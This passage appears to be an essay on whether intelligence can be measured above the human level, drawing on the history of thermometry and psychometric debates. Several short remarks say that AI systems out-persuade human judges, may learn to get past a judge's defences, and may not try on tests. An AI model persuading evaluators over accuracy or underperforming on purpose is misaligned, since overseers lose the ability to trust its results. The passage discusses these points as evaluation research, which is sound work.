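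Forecasting accuracy has an upper limit because some events are partly random. No mind can predict fair coin tosses correctly more than half the time in the long run. Two minds far more intelligent than ours might both predict everything that can be predicted and get the same score, even if one could do much more with that knowledge.

### Marking by persuasion

Some answers, such as advice on running an economy, never meet any such check, so people can only say whether they find them convincing.

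Human approval of answers that people could not have produced themselves has become weaker evidence of success. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems persuaded people better than debate champions did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A human marker's approval may therefore reflect the skill of the presentation more than the quality of the answer, and the problem gets worse as the examinee gets better at persuading. Debate is meant to reduce this risk by leaving the judge only a small question to decide, but it can't do so when the dispute is about whether a plan is wise overall.

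### Catching mistakes without knowing the truth

An examiner who can't tell whether an answer is right may still be able to tell that two answers can't both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) based a testing method on this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. In chess, for example, a position and its left-right mirror image are effectively equivalent if neither side can castle. A strong chess program gave opposite assessments of equivalent positions, so an examiner could tell that at least one assessment was wrong without knowing which.

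Researchers found similar mistakes in other fields. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse again, even though a record can only improve. An AI judge denied a defendant bail but granted it after the researchers added a serious crime to his criminal record.

With probabilities, the examiner can even calculate a minimum error. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a treaty will be signed by June and a 60% chance that it won't. These add up to 120% instead of 100%, so at least one of them must be off by 10 points or more, whatever the right probability is.

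Passing such checks proves much less than failing them. A forecaster that answered 50% to every question would always pass this check and be useless. Consistency may still be a clue to accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) found that the more consistent forecasters among the language models it tested also tended to be more accurate. An examiner could therefore use consistency to guess which forecasters were better before the outcomes were known. It is unknown whether that would still work for minds above the human level, particularly if their developers had trained them to be consistent.

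### Minimum and maximum levels

A verified solution shows that the solver can do at least that much with the help and resources it had. This minimum applies only to that kind of task, and it can rise when the solver solves something harder or when people realise that an old solution achieved more than they thought.

Failure doesn't establish a maximum in the same way. The mind may have had too little time, worked through a poor interface or not cared about the problem. The problem may also be impossible. For years, computer scientists assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that certain problems can't be solved quickly. In October OpenAI announced a disproof. If the disproof is right, any machine asked to prove the hypothesis would have failed, however intelligent, and the examiners would have concluded that the problem was too hard for it.

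## What would validate a scale above the human level

Suppose people can verify a hundred successes by one superior mind and a hundred different ones by another. To rank the two minds on a scale, somebody has to decide how much each success counts and then find evidence that the ranking is right. Within the human range, people whose relative ability we already know provide that evidence. If a new mathematics test put most mathematics professors below most ten-year-olds, we would know the test was at fault. Above the human range, we have no such cases to check against. Physicists once solved a similar problem for temperatures that no trusted thermometer could reach.

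### Thermometers that disagree

According to NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature*, a book by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, early thermometers agreed only at the points used to calibrate them. If we mark three thermometers 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, then when the mercury one reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

To find out which thermometer is right, we would have to know how each liquid expands with temperature, but learning that would require a thermometer we already knew was correct. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. Intelligence tests have the same problem. We want to infer ability from scores, but we can't observe ability separately to find out how the two are related.

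In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to get round the problem by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature the mixture should have. Where he calculated 40 degrees (on a scale with boiling water at 80), a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so he preferred mercury. But his calculation assumed that every degree of warming takes the same amount of heat, which John Dalton denied. Nobody can attempt the equivalent for intelligence, because we don't know how to combine two minds into one whose intelligence is exactly halfway between theirs.

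In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault asked for less. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, which he could check without any theory of heat. Mercury thermometers failed, because the type of glass affected the reading:

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
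| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

Two air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees. The mercury thermometers were 6.5 degrees apart at 350 degrees, but comparing them only between the freezing and boiling points of water would have given no sign of this.

Regnault's requirement could rule out a type of thermometer, but it couldn't guarantee that only one type would remain, because several types might each have been consistent and still have disagreed with one another. A thermometer containing a different gas did read almost 3 degrees lower than an air thermometer at 320 degrees.

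### Wedgwood's clay

Mercury boils at about 356°C, well below the temperature of a pottery kiln. In 1782 the potter Josiah Wedgwood proposed measuring the heat of kilns by how much clay shrinks in them. According to the Royal Society's *Degrees Wedgwood* (2023), he moulded pieces of clay to fit the widest part of a tapering brass gauge. After firing, a piece fitted further along the gauge, and he read the temperature from the marks. Scientists across Europe had no other method, according to Chemistry World's *Taming the fiery heat of kiln and furnace*.

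At first the clay scale had no connection with ordinary temperatures. Wedgwood linked the two with a piece of silver, whose expansion he could compare with mercury at lower temperatures and with clay at higher ones. He concluded that one of his degrees equalled 130 degrees Fahrenheit. The NYU notes include his figures for the melting points of metals alongside modern ones:

| Metal | Wedgwood's degrees | His conversion (°F) | Modern value (°F) |
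|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 27 | 4,587 | 1,984 |
| Silver | 28 | 4,717 | 1,763 |
| Gold | 32 | 5,237 | 1,948 |
| Cast iron | 130 | 17,977 | 2,100–2,190 |

Chang compares Wedgwood's temperature scale to a bridge of "three twisted planks" held together with a few nails. Others had trouble making clay pieces that behaved like his. His starting point, the temperature of red heat, was too high, and so was his conversion to Fahrenheit. He also had no reason to believe that clay shrinks or silver expands evenly as it gets hotter.

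A revised conversion roughly halved the size of the degree and lowered the figure for gold's melting point to 2,518°F. But Wedgwood's scale still had copper melting before gold, when it actually melts after, and no conversion could correct that order. Anyone could have discovered the error without a thermometer by heating the two metals slowly in the same furnace and watching which melted first.

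### How agreement replaced direct checking

Wedgwood's critics could instead time how long a hot object took to cool, weigh the ice it melted, measure how much it warmed a tank of water, or use the expansion of platinum or air. Each method relied on an assumption that nobody had verified, such as that platinum expands evenly. Chang argues that each was as poorly established as Wedgwood's clay, and that their main strength was that their results agreed.

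Their figures for the melting point of gold agreed only loosely, ranging from 1,301°F to 2,590°F. But even the highest was less than half of Wedgwood's figure, so his method was the outlier.

Thermometers came to agree much more closely at the cold end. On an expedition to Siberia between 1733 and 1743, Johann Gmelin didn't realize that the mercury in his thermometer had frozen, and he recorded a false reading of −120°F. By 1837 Claude Pouillet could measure mercury's freezing point without relying on mercury. He used a thermocouple, which turns a temperature difference into an electric current, after checking it against an air thermometer. It read −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that. The expansion of air, the expansion of alcohol and an electric current have little in common, so all three were unlikely to be wrong by the same amount.

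Chang lists two requirements for extending a scale. The first, overlap, is that the old and new methods should give consistent results where both work. The second, conformity, is that the new method should respect whatever the concept already means in the new range. Long before people could measure such temperatures, they knew that a kiln hot enough to melt gold was hotter than one that could only melt tin. Conformity could similarly require that a scale of intelligence never rank a mind below one it dominates.

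The physicist Percy Bridgman would have objected that a new method of measurement can't extend an old scale. In 1927 he argued that a concept means nothing more than the operations we use to measure it, so two methods give two concepts. On that view, shrinking clay and expanding mercury measure different things, and so do a contest rating and a score on a sequence test. Chang replies that Wedgwood connected his scale with Fahrenheit's because people already thought that kilns had temperatures in the ordinary sense. Many people likewise think that superior minds have intelligence in the ordinary sense, and Bridgman's definition doesn't settle whether they're right.

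Trusting platinum and ice because each agrees with the other is circular. Chang accepts this, and regards agreement as a way to improve knowledge step by step rather than as a strict justification.

### What physics had and psychology lacks

In the middle of the nineteenth century, physicists found something better than agreement. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature by means of an ideal heat engine, which takes heat Q₁ from a hot body at temperature T₁, turns some of it into work and gives up the remaining heat Q₂ to a cold body at T₂. His definition of 1854, as the NYU notes give it, is

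T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

so one body is twice as hot as another if a perfect engine running between them takes in twice as much heat as it gives up. It makes no difference what the engine contains.

No real engine is perfect, but the theory also implied that a thermometer containing an ideal gas would be exactly right. Unlike an ideal gas, real gases cool slightly when they flow through a narrow opening. James Joule and Thomson measured this cooling and calculated the air thermometer's error, which was at most about 0.04 degrees between 0 and 100, and about 0.4 degrees at 300. Machin's *Evolution of temperature measurement* dates the convergence of practical and theoretical thermometry to the late 1880s and early 1900s.

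Theory alone didn't determine the distances between temperatures. In 1848 Thomson had proposed a different scale, on which heat falling through any one degree does the same amount of work. A reading of 200 on an air thermometer was about 180 on that scale. The two scales put temperatures in the same order, as the Epoch index and the scale that doubles every five points do for AI models. Thomson had a physical reason for changing his definition, because he had come to accept Joule's evidence that heat turns into work. Nobody has a comparable reason for choosing between the two AI scales.

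There is no theory of intelligence that most researchers accept. Legg and Hutter's equation is the nearest equivalent to Thomson's definition, since it doesn't mention any particular test. But Thomson's ratio is the same for every substance, while Legg and Hutter's measure can rank two agents differently depending on the reference machine. There is also no equivalent of the Joule–Thomson experiment to measure how far a practical test departs from the ideal one.

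A theory also helps show whether an instrument measures the same quantity throughout its range. *Calibrating the theory of model mediated measurement* (2024) considers the objection that two instruments may agree where both work, yet the one with the greater range may develop an error, or measure a different quantity, in the part that only it can reach. It answers that both sides of a physical equation must have the same units, so if equations that include the new readings still balance in the extended range, that is independent evidence that the quantity is the same. Its example is physics at very high pressures, but psychologists have no such equations for intelligence.

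Extending the scale may still be possible without a theory. Regnault worked without one, and Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury eleven years before Thomson's first definition. But without a theory, a scale of intelligence has to rely on weaker kinds of evidence. Thermometry suggests four tests for such a scale.

### Agreement with older scales

A new scale should agree with the old ones on the minds they can both measure. Most of the published evidence is about this agreement. C-test ONE, critique-resilient benchmarking and SepaRank all agree well with older tests, with main correlations between +0.76 and +0.94.

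These correlations come mostly from models that human-made tests already rank. They are evidence that a new scale agrees with those tests where the two overlap, and a scale that didn't would be hard to take seriously. But Wedgwood's silver measurements also overlapped with the mercury thermometer's range, and his scale still put cast iron at 17,977°F, which is far too high. If two new scales rank every current model in the same order but would rank the next two machines in opposite orders, we can't use the correlations to decide which scale to believe.

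Failing an overlap test can be more informative than passing one. For example, the world-population scale gave poor estimates for one international survey, and that is a reason to doubt its figures for rarer abilities, which nobody can check.

### Agreement between independent methods

If two methods measure the same thing, they should rank minds above the human range in the same order. There are 120 ways to rank five minds, so two unrelated methods would agree by chance only once in 120 times, and three once in 14,400.

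Agreement between methods supports a scale only if the methods are unrelated. The three reference machines in Hernández-Orallo's study ranked the examinees in nearly the same order, but this is more like Regnault comparing thermometers of one type. Two of the machines belong to the same family of models and divide text into tokens in the same way. Language models also write or judge the questions in most of the newer tests and contests. If all these methods favoured minds that resemble language models, they would agree with one another and still be wrong about other kinds of mind.

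A sequence test, a contest and a record of machine-checked proofs would be a better combination. Researchers could try this approach on a small scale with chess engines, which already have ratings from games against one another. Computers have solved every endgame with seven pieces or fewer, so researchers could also rank the engines by how often they choose a winning move in those endgames, then compare the two rankings. No human would have to judge the moves.

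Disagreement between methods would be harder to interpret than it was for temperature. Chang points out that Regnault assumed an object has only one temperature at a time, so when two thermometers disagreed, at least one had to be wrong. If a contest and a sequence test rank two minds in opposite orders, one of the methods may be faulty, or each may be correctly measuring a different ability.

### Predictions made in advance

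A scale is more trustworthy if it predicts results that nobody knew in advance. The NYU notes list this among the qualities by which philosophers judge scientific progress. Suppose a scale ranks machine A above machine B. Its makers could publish that ranking, have independent mathematicians choose twenty new problems, and use a proof checker to determine which machine solves each one first. If the scale were useless, A would win sixteen or more of the twenty only about once in 170 attempts.

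The new tasks must differ from those on the original test. Otherwise, a correct prediction shows only that a machine that does well on one kind of question will do well on more questions of that kind. If the tasks differ, a correct prediction also gives the score a connection to what the machine can do, which Bostrom found missing from an IQ of 6,455.

Some predictions have already succeeded at lower levels of ability. The ADeLe levels predicted results on unfamiliar types of task, and C-test ONE's difficulties predicted success except among the hardest items. Such predictions can be tested only where people can recognise success, so they can't validate a scale for advice that nobody can check.

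### Weak judges in place of humans

We can't yet watch humans try to measure minds far above their own, but we can imitate the situation by having weak judges rank much stronger examinees. The organisers have better information than the judges and know the correct order.

Suppose two groups of chess beginners have to rank ten engines without seeing the official ratings. One group grades the engines' moves by their own judgment. The other has the engines play one another and records who wins. Only the second group's ranking should agree with the official ratings. If the results didn't distinguish the two methods, the trial would be a poor one.

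Marro and colleagues did part of this by replacing their human adjudicators with weak models. The human adjudicators all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science and had spent about 90 hours on the work. The weak models only judged disputes, however, and stronger models had written most of the hard problems and criticisms. C-test ONE also relied on a strong model to write its items. A full trial would give the weak models every task that humans would have to do.

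The organisers could repeat the trial with larger and larger gaps between judges and examinees. If a method orders 95% of pairs correctly when the examinees are slightly better than the judges, but only 70% when they are far better, we should expect it to do even worse above the human level. If accuracy doesn't fall as the gap grows, that is a reason to trust the method for somewhat larger gaps. This is still an extrapolation, and the method could fail at some larger gap, just as a thermometer that relies on the expansion of platinum fails when the platinum melts.

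A larger gap also wouldn't reproduce the effect of training. Developers train models to satisfy people, so the models may have learned how to get past a human judge's defences. Nobody trained the models in Marro and colleagues' experiment to persuade GPT-3.5. A fairer trial would first train the examinees against the weak judges.

None of the scales has results from independent methods on minds that are above the human level in general. On the other three tests, they compare as follows:

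| Scale | Agreement with older scales | Prediction of new results | Weak judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-population scale | Mixed | None | None |
| ADeLe levels | Good, with human raters | Good within the rated levels | None |
| C-test ONE | Good | Good except for the hardest items | Partial |
| Critique-resilient benchmarking | Good | Good for problems held back from the ratings | Partial |
| SepaRank | Good | None | None |
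| Ratings of chess engines | Few games against people | Good for closely matched engines | Unnecessary, because the rules decide who won |

Every one of these tests also assumes that the examinee is trying.

### Is there a quantity to measure?

In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, Michell (1997) argues that before all of this, scientists have to show that an attribute is a quantity. He distinguishes this task from estimating how much of the attribute something has, and argues that psychologists worked on the estimates without ever showing that abilities are quantities.

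Psychologists accept the hypothesis that psychological attributes are quantities without seriously testing it, and they hardly notice that it is a hypothesis. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, calls this a pathology of science. He blames S. S. Stevens, who defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule. Under that definition, social security numbers would be measurements of people, as Shalizi points out in *Measurement in Psychology*, a review of Michell's book of the same name. *Thorndike's Credo* defines "the psychometrician's fallacy" as the belief that every attribute we can put in order is also a quantity.

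Michell wants psychologists to test the hypothesis with a method called additive conjoint measurement. It looks at how two things together, such as ability and difficulty, determine a result. Suppose three models take three tests, with these success rates:

| Model | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 75% | 65% | 60% |
| Middle | 70% | 58% | 50% |
| Worst | 55% | 52% | 40% |

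All three tests put the models in the same order, and all three models find the same tests hard. We might expect to be able to give each model an ability and each test a difficulty so that success depends only on ability minus difficulty. But no such numbers exist. The best model does better on the hard test (60%) than the worst does on the easy one (55%), so

best − hard > worst − easy

The middle model does better on the easy test (70%) than the best does on the medium one (65%), so

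middle − easy > best − medium

Adding the two inequalities gives

middle − hard > worst − medium

which means that the middle model should do better on the hard test than the worst model does on the medium one. In fact it scores 50%, and the worst model scores 52%. With real data we would have to rule out sampling error, but a clear violation would mean that the order is perfect and the distances are meaningless, at least for this formula.

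In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) reply that Michell's arguments apply to older test theory but are largely irrelevant to item response models, such as the formula behind the Epoch index. They add that nobody can use such a model to test in isolation whether ability is a quantity, because another false assumption could also cause a bad fit. In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell (2004) answers that he was criticizing psychologists, not their models, and that what an experiment tests depends on what the experimenter already accepts.

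Michell seems right that a formula's good fit to the data doesn't by itself show that ability is a quantity. The Epoch index also gives each benchmark its own slope, which lets the formula fit more patterns and makes it harder to refute. But a ranking doesn't require ability to be a quantity, so his objection is only a problem for claims about distances or ratios, such as the claim that one model has twice the ability of another in bits.

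Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A mercury thermometer is valid because temperature exists and makes the mercury expand. Correlations with other tests may be evidence of validity, but they don't constitute it. On this account, a test could be valid for minds far above ours even if there were no human cases at that level and we could never confirm its validity.

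Validating a scale above the human level would require evidence about what causes scores to change, which is easier to get from machines than from people. Researchers can let the same program search for longer, or test copies saved at several stages of its training, and see whether the score rises. A rise would show that the score responds to changes in the machine, but not that the machine's intelligence had changed, since more search might only help with the kind of problem on the test.

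Comparing different AI models isn't enough to validate a scale above the human level. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a statistical model of differences between people doesn't describe a cause within any one of them. The Epoch index summarises differences between AI models well, but a single model may contain nothing that corresponds to its score of 150 or 167. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that general intelligence is not one thing, no test of it can be valid in Borsboom's sense, although a test of skill at chess or proving theorems still could be.
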